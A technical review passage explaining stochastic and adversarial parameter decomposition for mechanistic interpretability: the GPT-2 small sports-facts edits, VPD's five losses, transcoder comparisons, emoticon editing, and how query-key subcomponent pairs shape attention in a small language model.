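The subcomponents add up almost exactly to the original weights, with a mean squared error of $3 \times 10^{-9}$. To test the selected subcomponents, Christensen and Riggs set every mask equal to the predicted causal importance, which removes the unimportant subcomponents completely. The KL divergence from the original output was $10^{-4}$, whether they did this for all matrices at once or one at a time.

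The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems because SPD's training included the same comparison. Christensen and Riggs added a loss for masks set exactly to the importances, alongside SPD's losses for random masks, because it gave a less noisy training signal. Bushnaq and colleagues later cautioned that almost perfect reconstruction with these masks is easy to achieve by training for it directly, and that it wouldn't show that a decomposition had captured more of the model's computation. Christensen and Riggs also trained with random masks, but they don't give a separate final error for them.

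The attention patterns differ more than the outputs. The KL divergence between the original and decomposed patterns was 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. The first-layer divergence may be larger because only $m$'s attention matters there, so masking can change the pattern at other positions without affecting the answer. In that case, the circuit explains the prediction but not everything the first head does.

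Christensen and Riggs also compared SPD with a method based on singular value decomposition. That method repeatedly removed the smallest remaining singular component from whichever matrix could lose it with the least damage to the output, and stopped when the damage reached a set limit. SPD matched the model's output with a smaller decomposition than this method produced. This agrees with the earlier results on GPT-2 small, where the size of a singular value was a poor guide to its importance.

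### Two sports facts in GPT-2 small

Christensen and Riggs wanted to know whether they could study a particular behaviour of GPT-2 small without decomposing everything the model does. They used just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model correctly predicts the last word of each.

With so few examples, SPD can more easily learn a mechanism that the original model doesn't have. Most of the model's weights are unnecessary for predicting two words, so training can put new computation into subcomponents that the original model doesn't use for the task. For "Tiger Woods plays golf", a few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" into the residual stream, and SPD could then mark almost everything else as unimportant. Christensen and Riggs often saw signs of this, with many active subcomponents in the last layer and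 very few elsewhere.

They added partial reconstruction losses to prevent it. At each training step, these losses select a random set $\mathcal{M}$ of the decomposed layers, replace only those layers with their masked versions, and keep the original weights $W^l$ everywhere else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{partial}} = \mathrm{KL}\Bigl(f\bigl(x \mid W'^{\,l} \text{ for } l \in \mathcal{M},\; W^l \text{ for } l \notin \mathcal{M}\bigr) \,\Big\Vert\, f(x \mid W)\Bigr)$$

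Here $W'^{\,l}$ is the masked matrix. One version of the loss sets the masks equal to the causal importances, and another draws them at random. Suppose SPD adds a piece to the last layer that writes "golf" and has no counterpart in the original model. If the random set of masked layers leaves out the last layer, the piece is absent, and the masked earlier layers have to supply the information. If the set includes only the last layer, the piece adds "golf" to a residual stream already computed by the original earlier layers, so the output may be wrong. Christensen and Riggs gave these losses 100 times the weight of the corresponding losses for all layers.

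Christensen and Riggs found 96 active subcomponents, which they describe as a 99% reduction from the size of the whole model. But they don't list the matrices they decomposed, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe the work as covering a single layer of GPT-2 small. They also warn against comparing the 99% with figures from pruning. A head with no active query or key subcomponents still spreads its attention evenly, so it remains part of the computation.

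The sports-related subcomponents were in the first MLP layer, not in attention. Two were active only for the basketball sentence, at the name fragments "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only for the golf sentence, at "Woods". To test them, Christensen and Riggs edited the original weight matrix $W$. For a subcomponent with read direction $\hat{v}$ and write direction $\hat{u}$, both scaled to length 1, the edit is

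$$W \leftarrow W - (\hat{u}^\top W \hat{v})\,\hat{u}\hat{v}^\top.$$

This stops the matrix from turning the direction $\hat{v}$ into the direction $\hat{u}$. It isn't quite the same as deleting the subcomponent, because other subcomponents may contribute to the same connection.

The edits significantly reduced the probability of the correct sport in the matching sentence and had much less effect on the other sentence. For Kobe Bryant, the reduction was largest when the researchers suppressed directions for both parts of the name. They suggest this is because "Kobe" is already strongly associated with basketball, whereas "Tiger" usually isn't a name. They also checked for side effects on 100 sentences that GPT-5 wrote about unrelated facts, and these were largely unaffected. The edited model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the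 link from the athlete to the sport but not the reverse.

These results suggest that the edits are selective, but they don't show that the subcomponents represent "golf" and "basketball". The decomposition used only one sentence about each athlete, so a subcomponent that carries many kinds of information about Tiger Woods could look like one for golf. Testing other facts about him, and other golfers, would help distinguish these possibilities.

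It is also uncertain whether the model stores the facts in that layer. Christensen and Riggs ran causal tracing, a kind of activation patching that corrupts the input and restores individual activations. The results suggested that the facts could be edited in any MLP from layer 0 to layer 5. But removing the entire MLP where an edit seemed most effective didn't remove the basketball fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored. Removing the layer 0 MLP did remove the correct answer, but it broke the model in general. They conclude only that the link between athlete and sport is present as early as the first MLP, and that they may have found where it is stored.

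The GPT-2 small experiment used an older importance function that receives one position at a time, so it didn't test the attention-based version on a real language model. Neither model was tested with worst-case ablation, which sets the masks of unimportant subcomponents to do as much damage as possible.

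## Adversarial ablation and the first whole language model, April 2026

In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a small language model at once. The researchers were mostly from Goodfire and MATS, a training programme for AI safety research. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, causal importances and random masks, and adds the worst-case ablation that earlier experiments lacked. It also penalises subcomponents that perform several unrelated functions.

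### Why random masks are too lenient

Suppose a decomposition marks two subcomponents as unimportant on some input, but one adds 2 to an output and the other adds −2, so they cancel in the full model. If masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ scale their contributions, the error is $2m_1 - 2m_2$, and the squared error is $4(m_1 - m_2)^2$.

| Masks | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Both subcomponents removed | 0 |
| Both masks drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 | 2/3 on average |
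| One subcomponent kept and the other removed | 4 |

Removing both subcomponents in the pair together makes the decomposition look perfect, and random masks give an average squared error only a sixth as large as the worst case. The gap grows with the number of subcomponents. If 100 such pairs affect the same output, random masks give an average squared error of about 67, because most of the errors cancel. The worst masks keep every positive contribution and remove every negative one, which gives an error of 200 and a squared error of 40,000.

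A real decomposition has thousands of unimportant subcomponents at each token, and its reconstruction loss never reaches exactly 0. The average loss over random masks can therefore be low even when some masks give very bad reconstructions. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained decompositions without an adversary, they could find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. Their main decomposition also predicted text much better than a control run that differed only in lacking the adversarial loss, especially when they ablated the unimportant subcomponents almost completely.

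If a decomposition survives every mask, its explanations can also be combined. If one set of subcomponents accounts for the output on one text and another set does so for a second text, running the model with both sets should still give roughly the right output on both texts. Without this property, researchers could not combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole model.

### Searching for the worst masks

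As in SPD, each mask depends on the subcomponent's causal importance and on a number between 0 and 1, which Bushnaq and colleagues call the source. SPD draws the sources at random. VPD does too, but also runs a second optimiser that adjusts the sources to make the output as different as possible from the target model's. This optimiser uses projected gradient ascent. After each step in the direction that increases the loss most steeply, it sets any source below 0 to 0 and any source above 1 to 1.

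For the pair that adds 2 and −2, suppose the sources start at 0.6 and 0.5, where the squared error is 0.04. The gradients are 0.8 and −0.8. With a step size of 0.5, the sources move to 1.0 and 0.1, and the squared error rises to 3.24. The next step would take them to 4.6 and −3.5, so the optimiser clips them to 1 and 0, which is the worst case.

An unlimited adversarial search would be too strict, though. In theoretical models of superposition, unused circuits still add a little interference to the output. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add either 0.01 or −0.01, with random signs, so that their total is usually around 0.1 in size. Masks designed for that one text could keep only the positive contributions and raise the total to about 0.5. VPD would then have to classify all 100 circuits as important, even though the model isn't using them.

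Sharing the masks across a batch of texts prevents most of this. The signs of the interference differ from text to text, so masks that exploit the interference in one text have little effect on others, and the search has to find a flaw that affects many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this is also a more realistic test. Someone removing a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would use one set of masks for all inputs, and those masks would be unlikely to exploit the noise in many unrelated texts.

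The researchers share the masks in this way only for evaluation. In training, each of the 512 token positions in each of the 64 places in a batch has its own sources, which the optimiser carries over from one batch to the next. Each batch contains new texts, so the sources can't adapt to a single text for long. This method needs only three updates per training step, but it involves about 1.3 billion sources. The optimiser may also get stuck while the decomposition still has serious flaws, so for evaluation the researchers start with new sources for every batch and use more steps.

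### The five losses

VPD minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the masks that the adversary finds | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance minimality | High causal importance | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens | 0.0001 |
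| Remainder size | Weights that the subcomponents don't account for | 10,000,000 |

The loss weights aren't directly comparable because the losses have very different scales. Both reconstruction losses use KL divergence, and both mask only a random subset of the model's matrices at each step. Random masks remain useful because they keep training from stalling early and from sacrificing typical performance for worst-case performance.

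The remainder is the difference between a matrix and the sum of its subcomponents:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Adding the remainder back makes the sum exact by definition. But the remainder can have a high rank, so it could contain a lot of unexplained computation. VPD therefore always gives it a causal importance of 0 and includes it in both the random and the adversarial masking. If the model needed something in the remainder, masking it would damage the output. The size penalty also keeps the remainder small, and by the end of training the mean squared difference was $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$.

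The frequency penalty deals with a problem that limiting pieces to rank one doesn't solve. In earlier decompositions, some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the input had a strong positive component along the read direction and the other when it had a strong negative one. The importance loss gives VPD no reason to separate them, since one of the two new pieces would be important wherever the old one was. In the training code, Bushnaq and colleagues combine the two minimality losses into

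$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \Bigl[s_c + \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)\Bigr], \qquad s_c = \sum_{\text{tokens}} g_c^{\,p},$$

where $g_c$ is the causal importance at a token, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and the sum over $c$ covers all the matrices. Suppose one subcomponent does two jobs, each on 1,000 different tokens, with every importance either 0 or 1. The first term is 2,000 whether or not VPD splits the subcomponent. The product $s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$ is about 21,930 for the single subcomponent and 19,930 for two separate ones, so splitting it lowers the loss. If both jobs always occurred on the same 1,000 tokens, splitting would double both terms, so VPD would keep them together.

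Bushnaq and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the logarithm, which is that a piece the model uses more often has to be stored more precisely to keep the total error low. But they chose this form mainly by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best one.

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At $p = 2$, an importance of 0.1 contributes only 0.01, so VPD can keep many subcomponents slightly active early in training. At $p = 0.4$, the same importance contributes about 0.40, which pushes VPD to reduce weak importances to 0.

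Bushnaq and colleagues saw excessive splitting in SPD when they gave the minimality loss too much weight, mostly because SPD allowed slightly negative masks. VPD doesn't allow them, which largely eliminates the splitting.

### The model and its subcomponents

The target model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with six attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and then decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights. They left out the matrix that converts tokens to vectors and vectors back to logits. The "whole model" decomposition therefore covers every layer but less than half of the parameters.

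VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents, divided equally among the layers. It used far fewer of them in some layers than in others. In this table, a subcomponent is live if its average causal importance is above one in a million.

| Layer | Subcomponents available | Live | Average used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
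| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

The average token uses about 2% of the live subcomponents, or between eight and nine per matrix, far fewer than the matrices' maximum possible rank of 768.

VPD had only 512 subcomponents for each query and key matrix, fewer than the matrix's 768 dimensions. Superposition might require more subcomponents than dimensions, which this limit ruled out. If a query or key matrix has full rank, 512 rank-one subcomponents can't add up to it, so the remainder must have a rank of at least 256. The limit may not have mattered in practice, since VPD left most of its capacity unused.

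### How well the decomposition predicts text

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the decomposed model predicts text by its cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. They also reported how much of the target model's training compute is needed to reach the same score. None of the decomposed versions in this table include the remainder.

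| Version of the model | Cross-entropy | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importances above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1, at full strength | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Masks equal to the importances | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only importances above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 8.0% |

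A cross-entropy of 2.71 means the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 6.7%, and 3.02 means about 4.9%. Models improve slowly late in training, so even a 0.01 difference in loss corresponds to almost a fifth of the training compute.

The row for importances above 0 is the best test of the claim that about 205 subcomponents explain the model's output at a token. With only those subcomponents, the model predicts text about as well as the target model did after 12% of its training. Random masks give better results, presumably because they leave unimportant subcomponents at half strength on average. The subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant therefore together help with prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that importance is a matter of degree, and suggest a future version that would let researchers choose between a short, rough description and a longer,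 more accurate one.

For comparison, the VPD paper cites an SAE with 16 million features that recovered 10% of the training compute when it replaced the activations of one GPT-4 layer. VPD's figures are similar or better for a whole model. But the paper cautions that the comparison assumes the two models were trained about equally efficiently, and that the models differ so much in size that it is weak evidence about which method is better.

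The KL divergence from the target model was 0.24 under random masks and 0.93 in the final evaluation with new adversarial masks, although a longer search finds far more damaging masks. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues note that setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

### Transcoders as a comparison

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder trained on the same model. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder takes the input to one layer and can help reconstruct the outputs of that layer and later ones. The researchers replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much cross-entropy rose. They left the attention layers intact, so the comparison is not evidence that VPD explains attention better than other methods.

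Active parts are hard to count fairly because an MLP layer has two weight matrices, so VPD needs subcomponents from both, while one cross-layer feature can affect several layers. The researchers tried three counts: active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and total parameters in the active parts. VPD caused less damage than the transcoders at the same count on all three measures.

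But the methods had different training objectives. VPD learned to reproduce the model's final output, which the comparison measures, while the transcoders learned to reproduce the output of each MLP. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output as well, VPD's advantage disappeared. With 16 features active per layer, for example, one set of per-layer transcoders raised cross-entropy by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

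These transcoders worked well only under the conditions used to train them. With "clean inputs", every transcoder receives the original model's activations, even though transcoders replace the other layers too. With "passed-on errors", each receives activations that contain the errors of earlier transcoders. The third setting replaces only one layer at a time. The table shows the increase in cross-entropy, and a dash means Bushnaq and colleagues give no figure in the text.

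| Method | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with passed-on errors | Tested one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 | – |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with passed-on errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best | – |
| Per-layer transcoders trained one layer at a time | – | 0.56 to 0.99 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

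A good copy of each MLP would score about the same in all three tests. The transcoders' results suggest that they instead learned to compensate for one another's errors. Bushnaq and colleagues consider VPD's weaker best scores an expected result of staying faithful to the original computation. That is plausible, but VPD also had an advantage because it was trained on random subsets of matrices and many different masks, while each transcoder was trained under one set of conditions. Training transcoders on a mixture of all three conditions would show how much of VPD's stability comes from its more varied training.

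They also compared how easy the parts are to interpret, using intruder detection. In this test, a language model is given several texts on which a subcomponent or feature is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. When the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1, VPD subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained on individual layers, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. Ignoring these low importances is reasonable because it raised cross-entropy only from 2.94 to 2.95. The test only measures whether the texts have something recognisable in common, so a subcomponent could pass even if nobody knew what it wrote or how the model used it.

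### Feature splitting and repeated runs

To test for feature splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, the same, twice and four times as many available subcomponents as in the main decomposition, from about 19,000 to 156,000. The number of live subcomponents stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, with similar sparsity and reconstruction. Transcoders used nearly all the features they had, whether their dictionaries contained 4,000 or 32,000.

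It is unclear how this fits with the 9,972 live subcomponents in the main decomposition, which was one of the four runs. The test counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. Since importance can't exceed 1, any subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million should also meet that condition, so the count should have been at least as high. Perhaps the test ignored weak importances or left out some matrices. The flat trend is still good evidence against splitting if the researchers counted all four runs the same way.

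They also looked for splitting by comparing write directions between the smaller and larger decompositions. If a larger dictionary has split a feature, the original should resemble several of the new ones. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. Among features in the smaller per-layer transcoders, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger ones, while only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

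The VPD figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because separate VPD runs resemble each other much less in general, and a subcomponent with no match in another run counts as not having split. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the resemblance between runs by repeating each method with different random starting values, finding the most similar object in another run for every object in one run, and averaging those similarities.

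| Objects compared | Average similarity of best match |
|---|---|
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD subcomponents, with both directions combined | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on individual layers | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on individual layers | 0.61 |

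The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their directions. If both directions have a similarity of 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of only 0.25. Untrained subcomponents reach 0.01, so VPD finds some of the same structure each time. But grouping subcomponents into larger components raised the figure only to 0.32, so the runs differ in more than how they divide the same mechanisms.

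Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters. They think a network may have many equally good, mechanistically faithful decompositions, and they consider faithfulness more important than consistency. If they are right, an individual VPD subcomponent comes from one useful way to divide the weights and isn't necessarily a unit that the model itself uses. Claims about a particular mechanism would be more convincing if researchers found it in several runs.

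### The cost of predicting causal importance

The causal importance network is much larger than the model it helps to explain. It is a transformer with eight layers, a width of 2,048 and MLPs of width 8,192. The main groups of weights add up as follows:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $27{,}648 \times 2{,}048$ | 57 million |
| Attention | $8 \times 4 \times 2{,}048^2$ | 134 million |
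| MLPs | $8 \times 2 \times 2{,}048 \times 8{,}192$ | 268 million |
| Output | $2{,}048 \times 38{,}912$ | 80 million |
| Total | | 539 million |

This is about 19 times the 28 million weights in the decomposed matrices. The input is so wide because the network receives the activations entering all 24 matrices.

The first drawback of VPD is how much compute it needs. Training a network takes compute roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of tokens it processes. The target model has 67 million weights and trained on about 52 billion tokens. The importance network trained on only about 13 billion tokens, but it has many more weights, so it alone needed about twice as much compute as the target model. VPD also had to run the target model several times at each training step to test different masks. These runs need tuning, too. If the importance loss is weighted too heavily,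 the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the model poorly, and if it is weighted too lightly, too many subcomponents remain active.

The other drawback is that the explanation depends on the importance network, a large network that nobody has explained. Choosing 205 of 9,972 subcomponents can convey more than 1,400 bits of information, while naming one token from the model's vocabulary takes only about 16. In principle, the importance network could compute the right answer itself and select whichever subcomponents happen to produce it. Random and adversarial masks make this difficult, but the larger the importance network, the more the explanation relies on those masks.

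Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger target models will need a larger importance network. *Weights Read and Write Features*, which proposes a competing method, reports that VPD's decompositions of larger models were uninterpretable and poorly suited to editing.

### Changing how the model completes emoticons

If a subcomponent does what it seems to do, changing it should alter the model's behaviour predictably. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". This is difficult because ":" and "=" usually aren't part of emoticons, so the edit must depend on context.

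In one MLP matrix in layer 2, they found six subcomponents that were active mainly on the first character of emoticons. They picked one and changed its write direction $u_c$ to the direction $u_o$ that raises the logit for "o":

$$W' = W - \left(u_c + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\right) v_c^\top$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is correct because this subcomponent's reading, $v_c \cdot x$, is negative on emoticons. The two negatives cancel, so the logit for "o" rises.

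For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with LoRA, a common method that learns a low-rank change to a matrix. They trained it to predict "o" wherever the chosen subcomponent was important, while changing the surrounding predictions as little as possible. Then they measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each edited place, and on other tokens across the dataset.

| Method | Side effects near the edit | Side effects elsewhere |
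|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 10 examples | Better than manual edit | Worse than manual edit |
| LoRA, 947 examples | Better than manual edit | Better than manual edit |

The manual edit worked without any training examples, but LoRA was more precise when given enough data. Bushnaq and colleagues call the experiment very preliminary and say they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have subcomponents dedicated to them. This was also the first editing technique they tried, and they expect fewer side effects from a write direction chosen to avoid disturbing the next layer. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also reports a performance gap between the edit and fine-tuning.

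The experiment is mostly a causal test of the subcomponent's read direction, because the edit could be selective only if that direction distinguished emoticons from other uses of the same characters. It doesn't show what the subcomponent originally wrote, because the researchers replaced that part. They also measured success only where the subcomponent was important, so emoticons it doesn't detect wouldn't count as failures.

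A small hackathon project, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, offers some informal support from the same model. Its author fine-tuned the weights through selected subcomponents, and performance improved immediately after they switched to a single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. The emoticon edit changed only an MLP matrix, so it is not evidence about the attention subcomponents.

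## What the subcomponents of one attention layer do

Bushnaq and colleagues examined attention subcomponents mainly in the model's second layer (layer 1). It has 848 live subcomponents, the fewest of the four layers, and 386 of them belong to attention. The query matrix has 15, the key matrix 48, the value matrix 226 and the output matrix 97. VPD allowed up to 512 subcomponents in each of the query and key matrices, so the limit doesn't explain their low counts. In this layer, describing where the heads attend takes far fewer subcomponents than describing what information they move.

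Many of the pieces have a recognisable role.

| Subcomponent | Where it is active |
|---|---|
| Query 308 | Forms of "to be" and similar verbs |
| Key 119 | Punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words |
| Key 290 | Only line breaks and the markers between documents |
| Value 42 | "and", "or", "but" and "&" |
| Value 178 | Words for times and, less often, places, such as "December" and "South" |
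| Output 983 | Titles and introductions, especially of scientific papers |
| Queries 149 and 497 | The tokens just after the first token of a text |
| Keys 121, 315 and 357 | Mostly the first few tokens of a text |

The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote a short label for each subcomponent from up to 30 example passages. These labels are only a rough guide. For example, the labels for queries 149 and 497 omit position in the text, which is what matters for both.

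### How pairs of subcomponents add up to a score

An attention score depends on both a query and a key, so a query subcomponent does nothing by itself. The useful unit is a pair of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix.

The query matrix stacks the slices of all six heads. A query subcomponent has one read direction $v^Q_c$, which every head shares, and a write direction of 768 numbers, 128 for each head. Write $u^{Q,h}_c$ for the part that belongs to head $h$, and use the same notation with $K$ for keys. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, after the layer has normalised its size, then the query and key in head $h$ are

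$$q^h_i = \sum_c (v^Q_c \cdot x_i)\, u^{Q,h}_c, \qquad k^h_j = \sum_{c'} (v^K_{c'} \cdot x_j)\, u^{K,h}_{c'}.$$

This model uses RoPE, so the score is $(q^h_i)^\top R_{j-i}\, k^h_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. Substituting the sums and multiplying out gives

$$s^h_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{c,c'} (v^Q_c \cdot x_i)\; \Bigl[(u^{Q,h}_c)^\top R_{j-i}\, u^{K,h}_{c'}\Bigr]\; (v^K_{c'} \cdot x_j).$$

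Each term is a product of three numbers. The first is how much of the query subcomponent's read direction is present at position $i$, and the last is the same for the key subcomponent at position $j$. The middle number, in brackets, is the overlap between the two write directions after rotation. It depends on the weights, the head and the distance between the two positions, but not on the text.

The 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents form 720 pairs. The pairs' contributions add up only approximately to the attention score, because the sums leave out the remainders and the subcomponents that aren't live. The algebra is the same as in QK attribution, but the terms come from pieces of the query and key matrices rather than from features of the residual stream, so the same 720 pairs apply to every prompt.

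The same pair of query and key subcomponents can behave differently in different heads. Suppose heads A and B have queries and keys with only two numbers each, which RoPE rotates by 30 degrees per token. The query subcomponent's reading is 2 and the key subcomponent's is 1. In head A, the write directions have lengths 2 and 1.5 and line up exactly when the key is one token back. Their overlap there is 3, so the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 1 / \sqrt{2} \approx 4.24$ to the score. In head B, the lengths are 1 and 1.5, and the directions line up when the key is four tokens back.

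| Distance back | Added to the score in head A | Added to the score in head B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 4.24 | 0 |
| 2 tokens | 3.67 | 1.06 |
| 4 tokens | 0 | 2.12 |
| 7 tokens | −4.24 | 0 |

The same pair pulls head A's attention towards the previous token and head B's towards a token further back. If the key reading at some position were 0, the pair would add nothing there in either head. Real heads in this model have 64 pairs of numbers that rotate at different speeds, so the effect of distance can be much more complicated than a single wave.

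### Two measures of interaction

Bushnaq and colleagues use two measures to study these pairs. The first, the data-dependent interaction strength, is one term of the sum for a particular prompt, head and pair of positions, without the division by $\sqrt{d}$. It includes both readings, so it measures what the pair contributes on that prompt.

The static interaction strength describes the pair in general. It replaces each reading with the length of the read direction and a sign:

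$$S^h_{c,c'}(\tau) = \bigl(\sigma_c \lVert v^Q_c \rVert\, u^{Q,h}_c\bigr)^\top R_\tau\, \bigl(\sigma_{c'} \lVert v^K_{c'} \rVert\, u^{K,h}_{c'}\bigr)$$

Here $\tau$ is the distance between the tokens, and $\sigma_c$ is the sign (1 or −1) of the subcomponent's average reading on tokens where it is causally important. The lengths are necessary because doubling $u$ and halving $v$ would double the overlap without changing the subcomponent. The signs are necessary because reversing both $u$ and $v$ also leaves the subcomponent unchanged but would flip the sign of the overlap. In the example above, if both read directions have length 1 and both readings are usually positive, the static strength at one token back is 3 in head A and 0 in head B.

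To compare heads, the researchers standardise this measure within each head by subtracting the average strength over all pairs and distances and dividing by the standard deviation. They argue that differences in scale between heads are irrelevant because each head has its own softmax, but scale does affect attention weights, unlike adding the same amount to every score in a head. Doubling scores of 2 and 0 to 4 and 0, for example, changes the weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.98 and 0.02. The standardised measure therefore shows which pairs stand out within a head but not how strongly they affect its attention.

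### Attention to recent tokens

Head 1 of layer 1 is the model's main previous-token head. On average, it puts around 60% of its attention on the token before the current one. Several other heads in the layer also attend substantially to that token.

The researchers looked for the cause among the largest subcomponents, query 316 and key 329. These are also the most often needed, with query 316 causally important on 96.7% of tokens and key 329 on 99.8%. Their static interaction is strong at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, both in head 1 and in other heads. Because both are needed almost everywhere, the pair can act as a general preference for nearby tokens that depends little on what the tokens are. If both readings were exactly constant, the pair would add the same amount to the attention score for any two tokens a given distance apart.

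Two interventions support this account. In the first, Bushnaq and colleagues ablated query subcomponents one at a time and measured average attention at each distance. Ablating query 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head where it had been high, while ablating the others had no visible effect. In the second, they subtracted only the contribution of query 316 and key 329 from the attention scores on individual prompts. This also eliminated most attention to recent tokens in the heads that had it.

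The interventions complement each other. Ablating query 316 removes all 48 of its pairings, so it doesn't show that key 329 is the important one. Subtracting one pair isolates that pairing, but the researchers demonstrate this on example prompts and give no average effect. It isn't surprising that the other ablations made no visible difference, because a query subcomponent that matters on one token in a hundred could completely redirect attention there and still barely change the average.

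### Attention to syntax boundaries

Query 316 also interacts with key 119, which is causally important on 16% of tokens. Key 119 is active on punctuation, brackets, line breaks and the dollar signs that enclose LaTeX formulas, as well as some common words such as "the" and "and". Bushnaq and colleagues call these tokens syntax boundaries, although the common words fit that description less well.

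The query side of this pair is almost always active, so the key side determines when the pair has an effect. At an ordinary noun, key 119 is barely active or inactive, and the pair adds little or nothing to the attention score. Key 119 is strongly active at a comma, where the pair can raise later tokens' attention scores for that comma. How far back this works varies by head.

| Head | Effect on attention to boundary tokens |
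|---|---|
| 0 | Attends to those a few tokens back |
| 1 | Boundary tokens attend more to themselves |
| 2 | Attends weakly, and only to very recent ones |
| 3 | Unclear; perhaps only certain kinds, usually nearby |
| 4 | Attends to those many tokens back |
| 5 | Attends to those a few tokens back |

These descriptions come from the static strengths and from inspecting attention patterns on prompts, so they are less certain than the account of recent tokens. The researchers don't report an ablation of key 119.

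They suggest that some heads attend only to nearby boundaries because other pairs compete with this one. That could happen because scores add up across pairs but attention weights don't. Suppose a head divides its attention among the previous token, a comma further back and one other word, which all start with equal scores. One pair adds 3 to the score of the previous token, and another adds 3 to the score of the comma. Either pair alone would give its token about 91% of the attention, but together they give each token 49%. Removing the first pair would then raise attention to the comma from 49% to 91%, even though the second pair hasn't changed. A pair therefore adds a definite amount to a score, but its effect on attention depends on which other pairs are present.

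Key 119 measures only one number, so it can mark a position as a boundary but can't carry much information about the kind of boundary. The value subcomponents could carry that information. To find the relevant ones, Bushnaq and colleagues calculated how often each value subcomponent is causally important on the same token as each key subcomponent. According to the labels in their web version, the value subcomponents most associated with key 119 include one for opening brackets and quotation marks, one for closing brackets, one for line breaks and indentation, and one for commas and semicolons.

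Being important on the same tokens is only weak evidence that two subcomponents work together. A value subcomponent for commas and a key subcomponent for punctuation will both tend to be important on commas, even if the heads that use one ignore the other. The researchers suggest that the model uses the information to close brackets, continue lists in the same format or track whether it is inside a quotation. They note that confirming this would require studying how later layers use the values.

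### Detecting "it is" and "there is"

Both behaviours so far depend on a query that is active almost everywhere. Query 308 is more selective. It has a high activation on many copulas (verbs that link a subject to a description), including "seem", "remain", "become" and forms of "to be". A subcomponent's activation here is its reading multiplied by the length of its write direction.

However, query 308 usually isn't causally important on these verbs. It activates strongly at "was" in "he was excited", but ablating it there has little effect on the output. It tends to be important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. Many of these cases are existential constructions, such as "there is a problem", or expletive ones, such as "it is unusual", where "it" doesn't refer to anything.

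The three-part product explains the difference. Suppose query 308 has a reading of 3 at "is", and its overlap with a key subcomponent is 0.5. If that key has a reading of 2 at "it" and 0 at "she", the pair adds 3 to the score for "it is" and nothing for "she is", before division by $\sqrt{d}$. The query is equally active in both cases, but without a matching key it can't affect attention, so it is unnecessary.

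The original SPD couldn't represent this because it predicted importance from one position at a time. VPD's importance network receives the whole text, so it can also assign a key subcomponent at "there" a different importance depending on which word follows.

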